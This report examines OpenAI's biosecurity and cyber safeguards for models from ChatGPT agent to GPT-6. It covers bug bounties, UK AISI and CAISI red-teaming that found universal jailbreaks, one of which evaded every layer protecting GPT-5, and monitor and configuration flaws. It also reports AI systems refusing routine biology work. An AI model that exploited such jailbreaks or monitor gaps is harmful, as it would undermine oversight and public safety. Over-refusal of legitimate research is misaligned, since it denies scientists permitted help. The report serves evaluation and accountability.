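By the time it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI was giving hired testers much more help. Four private organizations tested for more than a month, starting on June 3. Unlike ordinary users, they could read the monitor's reasoning and see immediately how the classifiers had labeled each message. This let them look for weak points systematically instead of guessing why an attack had failed. OpenAI said it had mitigated everything they found before launch.

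OpenAI also used over 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of a set of tasks with the best jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, an attacker could initially complete 10% of the tasks, but none after OpenAI made further changes.

This shows why one good test result isn't enough. The attack failed 90% of the time even before the changes, but it could still have been useful to someone willing to keep trying. The tasks were in cybersecurity, and OpenAI didn't publish an equivalent result for biology. The 0% also applies only to that attack. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model, and aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort.

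In September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on its own and outside tests.

### The public bounties

OpenAI launched its bounty for biological jailbreaks on the day it released ChatGPT agent, hoping to find any that its earlier testing had missed.

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) set ten questions on biological and chemical safety. The first participant to find one universal prompt that got the model to answer all ten from a new chat would win $25,000. The first team to get all ten answered using several prompts would win $10,000, and OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial successes.

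Anyone with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical or biological risk could apply. Applicants had to give their affiliation, a short summary of their track record and a 150-word plan. OpenAI also invited red teamers it already trusted. Everyone it accepted had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

| Model | Dates | Challenge | Top reward |
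| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT agent | Testing from July 29, 2025 | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| GPT-5 | Testing from September 16, 2025 | Ten questions on biology and chemistry, without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | Applications from April 23, 2026; testing until July 27 | Five questions on biology, without triggering moderation | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July |
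| GPT-5.6 and later models | From July 2026, with no end date | A set biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

Testing began 12 days after the agent's release and 40 days after GPT-5's, so neither bounty could have influenced OpenAI's release decisions.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) added the condition that the prompt must not trigger moderation, so a winner had to get past the automated checks as well as the model's training. The terms identified the target only as "GPT-5" and didn't specify whether participants could attack gpt-5-main, the fast model with no listed biology monitor, or only gpt-5-thinking.

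The next round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), was narrower in some ways. It covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, and it had five questions instead of ten and no separate prize for using several prompts.

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI turned the bounty into a continuing private program, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). New researchers can still apply, and OpenAI said it would tell participants about any later changes to the models covered. The reward is still much smaller than OpenAI's top reward for ordinary security flaws, which rose to $172,000 that November (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

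No result from any of these rounds appears to be public. OpenAI described the GPT-5.5 bounty in that model's system card without mentioning how the earlier ones had gone, and it gave no results when it announced the private program. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone won, how many people took part or whether OpenAI fixed anything as a result. The higher reward doesn't show whether anyone won, since OpenAI might have raised it because nobody had or because the first rounds had been useful.

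### What would an unclaimed prize show?

Even if OpenAI announced that nobody had won, the value of that information would depend on how hard people had tried. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a universal jailbreak exists. An unclaimed prize would lower that chance to about 9% if the contest had a 90% chance of finding an existing jailbreak, but only to about 41% if it had a 30% chance.

The size of the reward affects how hard people try. If a skilled tester could earn $100 an hour elsewhere and thinks they have a 10% chance of winning $25,000, the prize is worth $2,500 to them on average, or 25 hours of work. In the API campaign for GPT-5, hired experts took about 127 hours for each report with practically useful content, and a universal jailbreak that also beat the monitors would probably have taken longer. Some people will work for the challenge or to help make AI safer, but OpenAI can't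 count on that, so doubling the reward should help.

Another limitation is that only the first winner gets the main prize. This encourages people to work quickly, but once someone has won, the others have less reason to look for a second jailbreak. The July 2026 announcement doesn't say whether more than one person can receive the full $50,000.

The contest also measures something slightly different from the danger OpenAI is worried about. An unclaimed prize could understate that danger, because an attacker doesn't need one prompt that works on every question. Several prompts that each work on some of them could be just as useful. The $10,000 prize covered this possibility in 2025, but the GPT-5.5 terms left rewarding it to OpenAI's discretion. A successful entry could overstate the danger, because answering ten questions doesn't show that someone could keep using a jailbreak for months without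 being banned.

Despite these limitations, the bounties are a useful way to find flaws, though they are much weaker as evidence that none exist. Hired testers usually work for a fixed period before launch, and a bounty gives other people a reason to keep looking afterward. It costs OpenAI little if nobody succeeds, and if someone does, $25,000 or $50,000 is a small price for the chance to fix the flaw before an attacker finds it.

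### Should OpenAI keep the results secret?

Keeping the jailbreaks themselves secret makes sense. A working prompt could give anyone access to dangerous information until OpenAI fixed the flaw, and it might also work on other companies' models. The answers it produced would remain hazardous even after the fix. OpenAI might also need time to retrain the model if changing the monitors wasn't enough. Inviting strangers to collect this material would be hard to justify unless they promised to keep it confidential.

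But the agreement covers all findings and communications, not only the dangerous details. The public terms give no date after which participants can publish. A participant who thought OpenAI had ignored a serious flaw might be unable to warn anyone, and other developers can't learn from the results. OpenAI also decides whether the public hears about a failure of its own safeguards, and it has an obvious reason to stay quiet.

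OpenAI could publish the number of participants, the hours they spent, the highest score and the time it took to fix each successful attack. These figures wouldn't help an attacker much. OpenAI published similar ones for Gray Swan, including the number of attempts and successes, so it evidently thought those were safe to release.

Outside testers have also reported safeguard failures without explaining how to exploit them. In December 2026, SecureBio described its pre-release tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. With the separate biology classifiers turned off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help getting past DNA safety screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request on the test. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout. The public learned which layer had failed, whether the others had held and how OpenAI responded,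 which is more than OpenAI has disclosed about any of its biology bounties.

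## What did the US and UK government institutes find?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) repeatedly got past OpenAI's biological safeguards, and one of its jailbreaks evaded every layer protecting GPT-5. According to OpenAI, UK AISI also concluded that the safeguards became substantially stronger during the testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran biology tests on both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, but neither CAISI nor OpenAI published the results. CAISI's best-known finding from that summer was a pair of security flaws in ChatGPT agent, which were unrelated to biology.

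### The agreements and the access

Both institutes worked with OpenAI under voluntary agreements. CAISI is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024, OpenAI signed its first agreement with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. THE Journal's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute to Collaborate with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reported that the institute would get access to new models before and after public release. OpenAI later renegotiated the terms to match CAISI's directives, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it referred to a "newly signed, updated agreement" covering scientific collaboration and testing before and after release.

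UK AISI was involved with the biological safeguards for longer and more closely. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that UK AISI began attacking them in May 2025, as an ongoing project rather than a check on a single launch.

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological work on ChatGPT agent | Attacking prototype safeguards | Attacking prototype safeguards |
| Biological work on GPT-5 | Testing capabilities and safeguards | Testing capabilities and safeguards |
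| Inside access OpenAI described in 2025 | Helpful-only models, unreleased safeguards, internal policy on biological misuse, the monitor's reasoning, account bans switched off | Early access to both systems |
| Biological results published in 2025 | Number and general type of successful attacks | None |

Each kind of access saved UK AISI time. Its testers could read in the policy text where OpenAI drew the line between allowed and prohibited answers, and could see in the monitor's reasoning why it had blocked something. OpenAI could also turn off individual safeguards to let the testers examine one layer at a time. With account bans switched off, the testers could continue after attempts that might have gotten an ordinary user banned.

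The two teams met roughly once a week from May until GPT-5's release in August. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI tried again. OpenAI sometimes built special versions of the system to follow up on the testers' findings.

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI gave the institutes specific biological questions to test with. Such a test can show whether the safeguards enforce OpenAI's rules, but not whether those rules restrict the right information.

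### Seven attacks that worked on ChatGPT agent

The testers ran the first rounds on o3 with an earlier set of safeguards, before the agent was ready. Over four rounds of attacks and repairs, they found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's wording makes it somewhat unclear whether CAISI helped find them, but the company credits UK AISI's investigations in the same passage.

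OpenAI had patched all seven known attacks by the time it published the agent's system card. It said it would share the updated system with UK AISI for further testing, so UK AISI had apparently not finished checking it when the agent launched. The patches don't show how many other attacks remain.

OpenAI published the total of seven attacks but not the number found in each round, which would have helped readers judge whether more remained. If the testers found four in the first round, then two, one and none, they may have been running out of weaknesses to find. If they found one in the first round and two in each later round, there were probably more to find.

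### A jailbreak past every layer of GPT-5

UK AISI found several jailbreaks that overcame gpt-5-thinking's trained refusals without making the model less capable. In most cases, OpenAI's output monitor still flagged the content the model produced. But one jailbreak evaded all the layers of safeguards, and OpenAI wrote on the day it released GPT-5 that this jailbreak "is being patched."

This was more serious than anything OpenAI reported from its private testers. They found one possible attack that got past the monitoring system, but it made the model's answers much worse.

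It also raises doubts about how well the earlier repairs worked. OpenAI used the same monitoring models for GPT-5 as for ChatGPT agent, and it had just improved the agent's defenses against seven universal attacks. UK AISI found another one within weeks, which suggests that those repairs had not removed the underlying weaknesses. This is uncertain, though, because UK AISI was testing prototypes and may have found the new jailbreak in a version without all the repairs.

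In September, OpenAI wrote that UK AISI had submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports in total. It didn't explain how these overlapped with the seven universal attacks and the GPT-5 jailbreaks. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product, others to fix how it enforced its policies or to train its classifiers further. OpenAI also tested its improved monitors on a set of universal jailbreaks UK AISI had found, but it didn't specifically confirm that it had fixed the one that evaded every layer of GPT-5's safeguards.

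Some of the weaknesses UK AISI found by testing the complete product were in how OpenAI had connected its parts. Harmful content could enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. OpenAI said it fixed these configuration flaws. The accuracy figures OpenAI published for its monitors don't account for such flaws, because they measure only how well the monitors classify content that reaches them.

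### How much easier did inside access make it?

OpenAI argues that these weaknesses would have been much harder for real attackers to find. Attackers can't read the monitor's reasoning or OpenAI's internal policy, and OpenAI can ban them. Few would have UK AISI's combined expertise in biology and in breaking AI models.

OpenAI also reported UK AISI's view that the full moderation system was "substantially strengthened" over the course of the work. Toward the end, finding a universal attack that evaded the whole system required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. UK AISI therefore thought that monitoring would probably identify anyone trying to develop such an attack, eventually leading to a ban.

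Even a monitor that misses most individual jailbreak attempts could reveal that someone is attacking the system. Suppose an attacker needs 200 messages to develop a jailbreak, and each message has an independent 5% chance of raising a flag. The attacker would raise about 10 flags on average and would have less than a 1 in 25,000 chance of raising none.

But a flag stops an attacker only if OpenAI acts on it in time. UK AISI's testing could not measure how quickly OpenAI would act, because OpenAI had switched off the bans. OpenAI tested enforcement separately but didn't publish how long the bans took.

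The argument also applies mainly to people who develop a jailbreak themselves. Someone who gets a finished jailbreak from another person could avoid most of the flags that developing it would have triggered.

UK AISI's findings are still relevant even though its privileged access gave it advantages that attackers lack. It was one team working for about three months, while a widely used product can attract many attackers for as long as it is available. The weaknesses were real, even if UK AISI found them sooner than an outsider would have. Testing with inside access is also the best way to find weaknesses before release. If UK AISI had found none despite its advantages, that would have been much stronger evidence for the safeguards than the same result from testers using the ordinary product.

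The results are good evidence that the safeguards became harder to break between May and August 2025. They are also strong evidence that when GPT-5 launched, OpenAI still relied on catching skilled attackers rather than blocking every dangerous answer.

### CAISI's work on biology

Much less is known about CAISI's biological testing. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to prototypes of ChatGPT agent's safeguards, and CAISI later evaluated GPT-5's safeguards and its biological and chemical capabilities. The two system cards describe this work but give no separate results from CAISI, so outsiders can't tell whether it found jailbreaks of its own or agreed that the models might be close to the High threshold.

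In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported the first specific finding. CAISI received two versions of GPT-5.5, one representative of the planned launch version and one that refused fewer biological requests. With other parts of the US government, it examined whether the models could give biology experts technical help in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. It found no sign of a broad increase in such capabilities over the helpful-only version of GPT-5.

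GPT-5.5 had outscored gpt-5-thinking on SecureBio's virology test, but CAISI's result suggests that higher scores did not necessarily make the model much more useful to experts. The result does not rule out improvements in particular areas.

It is also weak evidence about whether either model had High capability. CAISI was interested in experts, while the High threshold concerns novices. Because CAISI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5 rather than with 2021 tools, both models could have been well above or well below the threshold.

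### The two security flaws in ChatGPT agent

CAISI's other project in July 2025 aimed to protect ChatGPT agent's users from hackers. The agent can browse websites where its user is logged in, so someone who took control of it could do a lot of damage. Early access to the agent helped CAISI understand how the system worked, and CAISI later tested the released product.

It found two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI said that, under certain circumstances, they could have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer systems available to the agent during that session and impersonate the user on other websites they were logged in to.

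CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections would block an attack. It then combined them with a weakness specific to AI agents and built a complete attack that worked about half the time. CAISI used ChatGPT agent to help find the flaws. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report.

None of this is evidence about whether the agent could help someone make a biological weapon or how well its biological safeguards worked. The quick repair also doesn't show that OpenAI can fix biological jailbreaks as fast, because engineers can often correct a specific software flaw directly, while a jailbreak may exploit a general weakness in how a model or monitor interprets language.

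The project shows why outside testing should continue after a release. It also shows that a protection can look sufficient when testers examine each weakness separately but still fail when someone combines the weaknesses.

### What the institutes published themselves

Almost all the details about the 2025 testing come from OpenAI. The day after OpenAI's September article, UK AISI published a short post, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The institute confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had provided in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards, but it gave no findings and directed readers to the companies' accounts.

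CAISI's parent agency, NIST, published *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* on September 25, 2025. The publication similarly describes work on security and measurement, reports no biological results, and refers readers to the companies.

The public therefore learned of UK AISI's favorable view of the safeguards mainly from OpenAI, the company it was assessing. OpenAI probably didn't seriously misrepresent that view, since UK AISI recommended the article the next day. But OpenAI chose which conclusions to include, and readers can't tell whether it left out any reservations UK AISI had.

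The institutes had already published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024, which UK AISI lists on its blog. UK AISI could have published similar details about its tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards, such as the number of attacks per round, the hours each one took and whether the final repairs worked, without revealing the attacks.

UK AISI released some figures of this kind in its Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, without naming the systems. UK AISI wrote that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It compared its attacks on the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart:

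| | Earlier system | Later system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert time needed | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| What the attack required | A publicly known weakness | A new universal jailbreak |

That is roughly a 40-fold increase, though seven hours is only about one working day for an expert. UK AISI expected that a novice would need far longer. The comparison measured whether the systems answered prohibited questions and did not test whether a novice could have used the answers. It supports the general claim that companies had improved their biological safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell whether either system was OpenAI's.

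UK AISI attributed the progress to extra layers of protection and to companies putting more effort into finding and fixing jailbreaks. It found little sign that more capable models were automatically safer. In data from a public competition, general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. A company therefore can't assume safeguards that worked on one model will work as well on its successor.

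The institute was also more modest than OpenAI about what safeguards can achieve. It wrote that they won't prevent all misuse but can delay when dangerous capabilities become cheap and widely available. Governments and researchers could use that time to prepare. Safeguards could help with this even if experts can still break them.

### Later tests focused on hacking

UK AISI has since published more about OpenAI's models, mostly on cybersecurity and the behavior of AI agents. None of the posts listed on its blog through October 2026 is specifically about OpenAI's biological safeguards. The most relevant may be a February 2026 post in which the institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation could reduce the expert time an attack requires, which would weaken one of the main reasons for confidence in the 2025 results.

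In the spring of 2026, UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reported that the institute's red team broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

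The same thing happened with GPT-5.6 in July. UK AISI had the same internal information about the monitors as OpenAI's private testers, and could read the exact policy wording. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and they didn't appear to weaken the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific attacks before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI's summary of this work includes no results for biology.

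The biological safeguards were probably stronger than those in other areas. UK AISI wrote in its 2025 report that jailbreaks are often much easier to find outside biology, partly because some companies have added monitors specifically for biological misuse. On OpenAI's own difficult examples, the GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biological content, compared with 80.6% for cybersecurity.

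However, OpenAI used the same basic monitor design for cybersecurity and biology, so a weakness in that design could affect biology too. UK AISI's repeated success in cybersecurity is a good reason to want equally detailed results for biology, particularly since its last published findings on OpenAI's biological safeguards date from 2025.

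## Which researchers can get fewer restrictions?

Researchers can get fewer biological restrictions if they work for an organization that OpenAI has vetted, such as a drug company, a research institute or a government laboratory. OpenAI promised this kind of access in June 2025, before it treated any model as High, but it has apparently never announced an opening date or participants for the program it described with ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. The first users it named publicly were customers of GPT-Rosalind, a biology model it launched in April 2026.

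### What the restrictions cost scientists

OpenAI's safeguards sometimes block scientists' harmless questions by mistake. In other cases they withhold help by design, because OpenAI's rules against detailed help with high-risk dual-use biology also cover work on vaccines and drugs.

Better filters could reduce mistakes, but they couldn't solve the problem of ambiguous requests. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that the harmfulness of such a request depends on who is making it and why, not on its content. A company that sees only the request has to turn away some legitimate users or help some dangerous ones.

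Before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, its expert testers flagged 25 cases of needless caution. The testers were trying to get dangerous answers, so the number doesn't show how often ordinary biologists would face needless refusals. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards would "sometimes accidentally prevent safe uses of the product," and thought they were more likely to refuse harmless questions than to allow dangerous answers.

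A later test suggests that the problem can be large. LatchBio, which makes data software for biologists, gave AI agents routine research tasks and tasks designed to contain a threat. In its *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the threat tasks, depending on the model and the software running it. Most refusals came from the API's filters rather than the models. With GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 40% of the routine tasks.

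These tasks may not be typical of biology research, and the result doesn't show how often the 2025 models refused. But a filter that stops a lot of routine work and misses many threats provides little protection relative to the disruption it causes.

In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, an academic complained of blanket refusals of ordinary biomedical research requests. One complaint can't show how common the problem is, but OpenAI has acknowledged that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers."

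If delays took two hours a month from each of 10,000 scientists, the total would be 20,000 hours a month, roughly the working time of 125 full-time researchers. These numbers are hypothetical, and neither 2025 system card estimates the actual time lost. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes the vast majority of AI use in biology as legitimate and says that only "a narrow slice" of hazardous information and capabilities should be secured.

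### The program OpenAI announced in 2025

In its June 2025 warning, OpenAI said it was developing policies to give vetted institutions access to "maximally helpful models." It announced a trusted access program for ChatGPT agent in July. In August, it called the program the Life Science Research Special Access Program and planned to add gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini to it.

Both system cards list the same admission criteria. OpenAI would consider an applicant's biosafety and security controls, its intended use of the model, and other signs of good governance. Approved customers would get detailed answers about dual-use biology, but the system would still block help with weaponization, and OpenAI's usage policies would still apply.

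According to OpenAI's help page *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the program is for "select institutions" that already have service agreements with OpenAI. They have to request an application from their account representative, and OpenAI continues to monitor them for abuse.

The page gives no opening date, names no participants, and describes the program as one OpenAI is still building. But it also describes what happens "when we grant access," so OpenAI may have admitted some institutions privately. Outsiders can't tell whether any scientist has used a less restricted version of ChatGPT agent or GPT-5. The restrictions on researchers took effect in July 2025, and the first alternative with publicly named users came nine months later.

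### How GPT-Rosalind differs from ordinary ChatGPT

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind on April 16, 2026, for qualified business customers in the United States. OpenAI said in *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) that it was working with Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute, Thermo Fisher Scientific and others. Axios reported in *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) that more than 100 scientists had recently called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data used to train AI.

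OpenAI released an updated model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, in June and opened access to eligible organizations worldwide. According to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*, the new version scored 63.2% on a test of practical laboratory help, versus 55.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. The gains were smaller in medicinal chemistry (27.5% versus 25.1%) and genomics (21.6% versus 20.4%).

For many scientists, the bigger difference may be that the model rarely refuses. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, but still to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a weapon. OpenAI also left out the monitors that block dangerous answers in real time for ordinary users, and relies mainly on vetting customers beforehand and looking for signs of misuse afterward.

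If GPT-Rosalind-5.5 answers a request it should have refused, no automated monitor stops the answer from reaching the user. This makes the safeguard against weaponization weaker than the 2025 plan suggested. OpenAI may have left out the monitor because it would have interrupted too much legitimate work.

### Several ways to apply

By late 2026, OpenAI offered several kinds of access. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers, Discovery and Research, with different models and safeguards. Organizations approved for Discovery need a further review before they can move to Research. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate program for the company's general models.

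| Route | Who can apply | What approval provides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organizations with a legitimate biology purpose | OpenAI's general models, though the terms don't specify which restrictions change |
| Rosalind Discovery | Organizations with a business agreement | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 for everyday scientific work, with stricter monitoring than Research |
| Rosalind Research | Organizations that pass a more demanding review | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and, for a limited group, the GPT-6 version |
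| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | GPT-Rosalind in ChatGPT and Codex, but not the API |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Teams building defenses against biological threats | Free use of GPT-Rosalind through the API |
| Government access | Selected US and allied government bodies | GPT-Rosalind for approved public health and biodefense work |

OpenAI announced the last two in May 2026. Its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which is building systems to detect dangerous DNA orders, as one of the first developers OpenAI was supporting. OpenAI was also working with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, and was giving access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works to speed up vaccine development.

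Academic groups, nonprofits and small or medium-sized companies anywhere in the world can apply for Rosalind Biodefense. In *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, OpenAI asks applicants to describe their project, budget, safety measures and plans for sharing the results. OpenAI reviews applications as they arrive and doesn't give rejected applicants detailed feedback.

OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) rules out dangerous gain-of-function research, even for approved defenders. Such research is, broadly, work that could make a pathogen more harmful, for example by helping it spread.

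### How a vaccine laboratory would get access

Suppose a vaccine company with 40 employees has a business agreement with OpenAI and wants GPT-Rosalind for 12 of its scientists. The table shows what OpenAI has published about each step and what it has left unclear. The identity check is the one described in *Request access*, OpenAI's form for the research preview, so the current check may differ.

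| Step | What OpenAI has published | What remains unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application | An authorized employee describes the research, shows a government ID and provides business information | How many applicants succeed and how long a decision takes |
| Review | OpenAI looks for public benefit, a way to report misconduct, controls on insiders and a named person responsible for safety | How it weighs these factors and what would disqualify an applicant |
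| Activation | An owner or administrator accepts the terms and gives access only to the 12 scientists | Very little, since the instructions are detailed |
| Use | The model can help plan experiments and work out why they failed, but should refuse to help with weapons | Where the boundary lies in difficult cases |
| Monitoring | OpenAI uses automated classifiers, patterns in account activity and, where available, specialist reviewers | How often people read conversations and how quickly they act |
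| Suspected misuse | OpenAI can ask questions, reduce access or end it | Whether the company can appeal |

One of the 12 might ask why a weakened virus is growing poorly in her experiment. Ordinary ChatGPT might give her only a general explanation, but GPT-Rosalind could suggest specific causes and changes to the procedure. If she asked for help turning a virus into a weapon, GPT-Rosalind should refuse, and the request might lead to a review.

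Vaccine research can be difficult to judge because researchers sometimes need to alter a virus, and a change that makes it easier to study or produce might also make it more dangerous. OpenAI says it considers whether the work matches the customer's approved purpose. This is a sensible test, but a malicious employee of a vaccine company could describe almost any virology question as vaccine research.

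### What if someone steals or misuses an approved account?

Careful vetting can't guarantee that every employee is trustworthy or that nobody will steal a password. If 500 approved organizations had 20 users each, and someone stole or misused one account in 1,000 each year, that would be ten accounts a year. Halving the users at each organization would reduce that to five, which is one reason OpenAI requires customers to give access only to people who need it.

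OpenAI's terms for its general models also require customers to monitor for insider threats and to tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect unauthorized access or misuse. This only works if the customer notices the problem. OpenAI would have more trouble spotting misuse in the account of a laboratory that studies viruses every day than in an ordinary account, because questions from someone with stolen access might look normal there.

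In September 2026, Common Dreams, citing NBC News, described five cases in which Anthropic suspected that researchers had concealed their identity or location, had ties to the government or military of a country Anthropic had banned, or both. In one case, the request came through another company's platform. OpenAI's terms address this route by prohibiting customers from giving outsiders access to GPT-Rosalind through their own products.

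In OpenAI's favor, most approved users are trained scientists rather than the novices the High threshold is about. But OpenAI's threat model also includes experts, and a stolen account could give a novice the detailed help that the ordinary safeguards block. Selective access is still much safer than offering the same help to everyone if OpenAI can detect misuse quickly, but it hasn't published evidence that it can.

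### Do the rules favor large institutions?

Large organizations had an advantage at first. OpenAI limited the launch to business customers in the United States, and large companies were prominent among the users it named. The governance requirements also favor large organizations because much of the cost is fixed. If meeting them costs $20,000, a company with 200 scientists pays $100 per scientist, while a laboratory with four pays $5,000 per scientist. The terms for OpenAI's general models also make most customers responsible for certain legal costs if someone violates the rules, which a small laboratory may be less able to afford.

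The academic who complained on OpenAI's forum was particularly concerned about researchers in Brazil and other countries outside the major research centers. These researchers may have fewer alternatives if the model refuses to help.

OpenAI has addressed some of this by opening GPT-Rosalind to organizations worldwide within two months and offering a managed workspace to those without an Enterprise account. Its academic plan now gives free seats to eligible US university laboratories, and Rosalind Biodefense is free for approved teams in any country. But a small Brazilian laboratory whose work isn't related to biodefense qualifies for neither, so it would have to use one of the routes designed for organizations. Extending the academic plan to other countries would be the most direct solution, although OpenAI might find it harder to verify laboratories in places where it has few contacts.

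### Should a company decide who gets access?

OpenAI has a lot of discretion over access. Under the terms for its general models, it can suspend a customer without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for safety, security or its business. The published terms don't describe an independent appeal. OpenAI also has a commercial interest, since the companies it reviews may become valuable customers.

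Scientists whom OpenAI refuses can still do their research without its model or with another company's. Someone has to decide who gets help that is too dangerous to offer everyone, and OpenAI knows its own models best. If it had no right to turn applicants away, it would probably have to withhold that help from everyone.

This defense will weaken if such models become essential to biology, because a laboratory denied access without explanation might then fall behind. OpenAI could reduce this problem and still refuse dangerous applicants. For instance, it could publish how many organizations it approves in each country and let outside biosafety experts review disputed rejections. NTI asked in 2025 how OpenAI would vet researchers and balance their needs against security. OpenAI has since answered much of the first question through its later programs, but outsiders can't judge how well it balances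 the two without figures on approvals, rejections and misuse.

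## How did critics and biosecurity experts respond?

The specialists who reviewed the designations in 2025 mostly thought OpenAI was right to add safeguards before it had proof they were necessary. They were less convinced that the safeguards and security were good enough, or that the public should have to rely on the company's own judgment. Other critics thought AI companies exaggerated the danger, and some scientists complained that biology filters interrupted harmless work.

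Later events gave the most support to worries about OpenAI's security and self-policing. Evidence is still mixed on whether the danger was exaggerated.

### Praise for acting without proof

The warmest response came from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* recommended OpenAI's approach as a model for companies and universities. Teran praised the precautionary label and approved of the detailed system card, the use of outside testers and the plan to keep monitoring and repairing the safeguards after launch. OpenAI had also consulted government researchers and nonprofits at a biodefense meeting that July.

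Teran wrote that the real test would be how the protections performed over the following months, and asked how well they would resist jailbreaks. Within weeks, UK AISI partly answered that question by finding a jailbreak that evaded every layer protecting GPT-5. Teran's most important question, how quickly OpenAI could catch and stop a malicious user, still has no public answer because OpenAI has not published how long it takes to ban users.

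Teran gave OpenAI too much credit by writing that it had "discovered" that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of interaction with an AI system. OpenAI had assumed this in its threat model.

Teran also hoped that other developers would follow. By August 27, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Until three months earlier, companies had said that their models did not. But DeepMind published almost nothing about its safeguards, and xAI said it had "filters" without explaining what they were or how well they worked.

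Mowshowitz, who had reviewed OpenAI's framework in April, also supported the decision. In *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, he argued that a company should add safeguards once it might need them instead of waiting for proof. He objected to the idea that a precaution was a mistake if nothing went wrong afterward. But he didn't think this approach would be enough for later models, and noted that outsiders would find it hard to verify how effective OpenAI's efforts were.

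### Alarm that OpenAI had a choice

The AI policy newsletter Transformer responded on July 18, the day after ChatGPT agent's release. Its article *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* credited OpenAI with taking precautions but expressed alarm that the public was "relying on the good graces of AI companies" to take them.

Transformer's main example was xAI, which had released Grok 4 a week earlier without any safety information. Testers then found that the model would give detailed instructions for making two nerve agents. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, responded that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities even though it hadn't published the results. Outsiders couldn't check whether this was true, which was part of Transformer's complaint.

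Transformer also pointed out that one company's caution does little about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. It called for faster progress on defenses that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

The newsletter was more positive about UK AISI. OpenAI had patched seven universal attacks found in the government testing, and Transformer believed this was the first time a government body had directly made a model safer. Mowshowitz was similarly impressed by UK AISI's work on GPT-5. He thought the US institute, CAISI, seemed to have found nothing useful, but neither CAISI nor OpenAI had published CAISI's biological results, so the lack of public findings is little evidence of what it found. Both institutes were testing under voluntary agreements, so the safety improvements also depended on OpenAI's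 cooperation.

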